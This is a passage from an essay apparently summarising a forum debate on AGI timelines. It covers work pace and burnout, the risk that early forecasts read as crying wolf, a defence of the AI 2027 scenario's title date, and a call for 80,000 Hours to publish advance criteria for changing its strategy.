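People also disagreed about how hard to work. One person thought most people should relax now and work harder as AGI approaches, while a few should always work as if it were close. Another said that persistent 70-hour weeks reduce output and lead to burnout. Others disagreed, citing their own experience, and one blamed burnout on work that never seems to pay off. Neither side produced much evidence. The effect of extra holiday is easier to assess. Someone who takes four weeks off each year instead of two loses 4% of their working time, so the extra rest only has to make them slightly more productive to make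 up for it.

The best working pace also depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who works 70 hours a week and burns out after three years has worked as many hours as someone who works 45 hours a week for four years and eight months. If every hour is equally useful, the 70-hour week gets more done only if AGI arrives before then. Tired people probably do worse work, so the break-even point is probably earlier.

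The post's author also worried about crying wolf, arguing that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster either as negligible or as a firm prediction. If the disaster doesn't come on time, they may dismiss later warnings, including better ones. Another commenter added that surprising forecasts attract the most attention, so the public hears much more about the earliest dates than about the field's typical view.

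Daniel Kokotajlo defended *AI 2027* in the replies, saying that he had believed the timeline was that short and that a footnote on the scenario's front page had mentioned the authors' somewhat later median forecasts. That is a fair defence of his honesty, but a footnote does little to correct the impression given by a date in the title.

Organisations can limit the damage by deciding in advance what would change their plans. After 80,000 Hours announced its new focus, the commenter untanglerfish asked it to promise to return to its old one if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. Publishing a list of these signs would let outsiders check whether it responded to them, and the list would be more convincing if the organisation wrote it before any of the dates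 passed.
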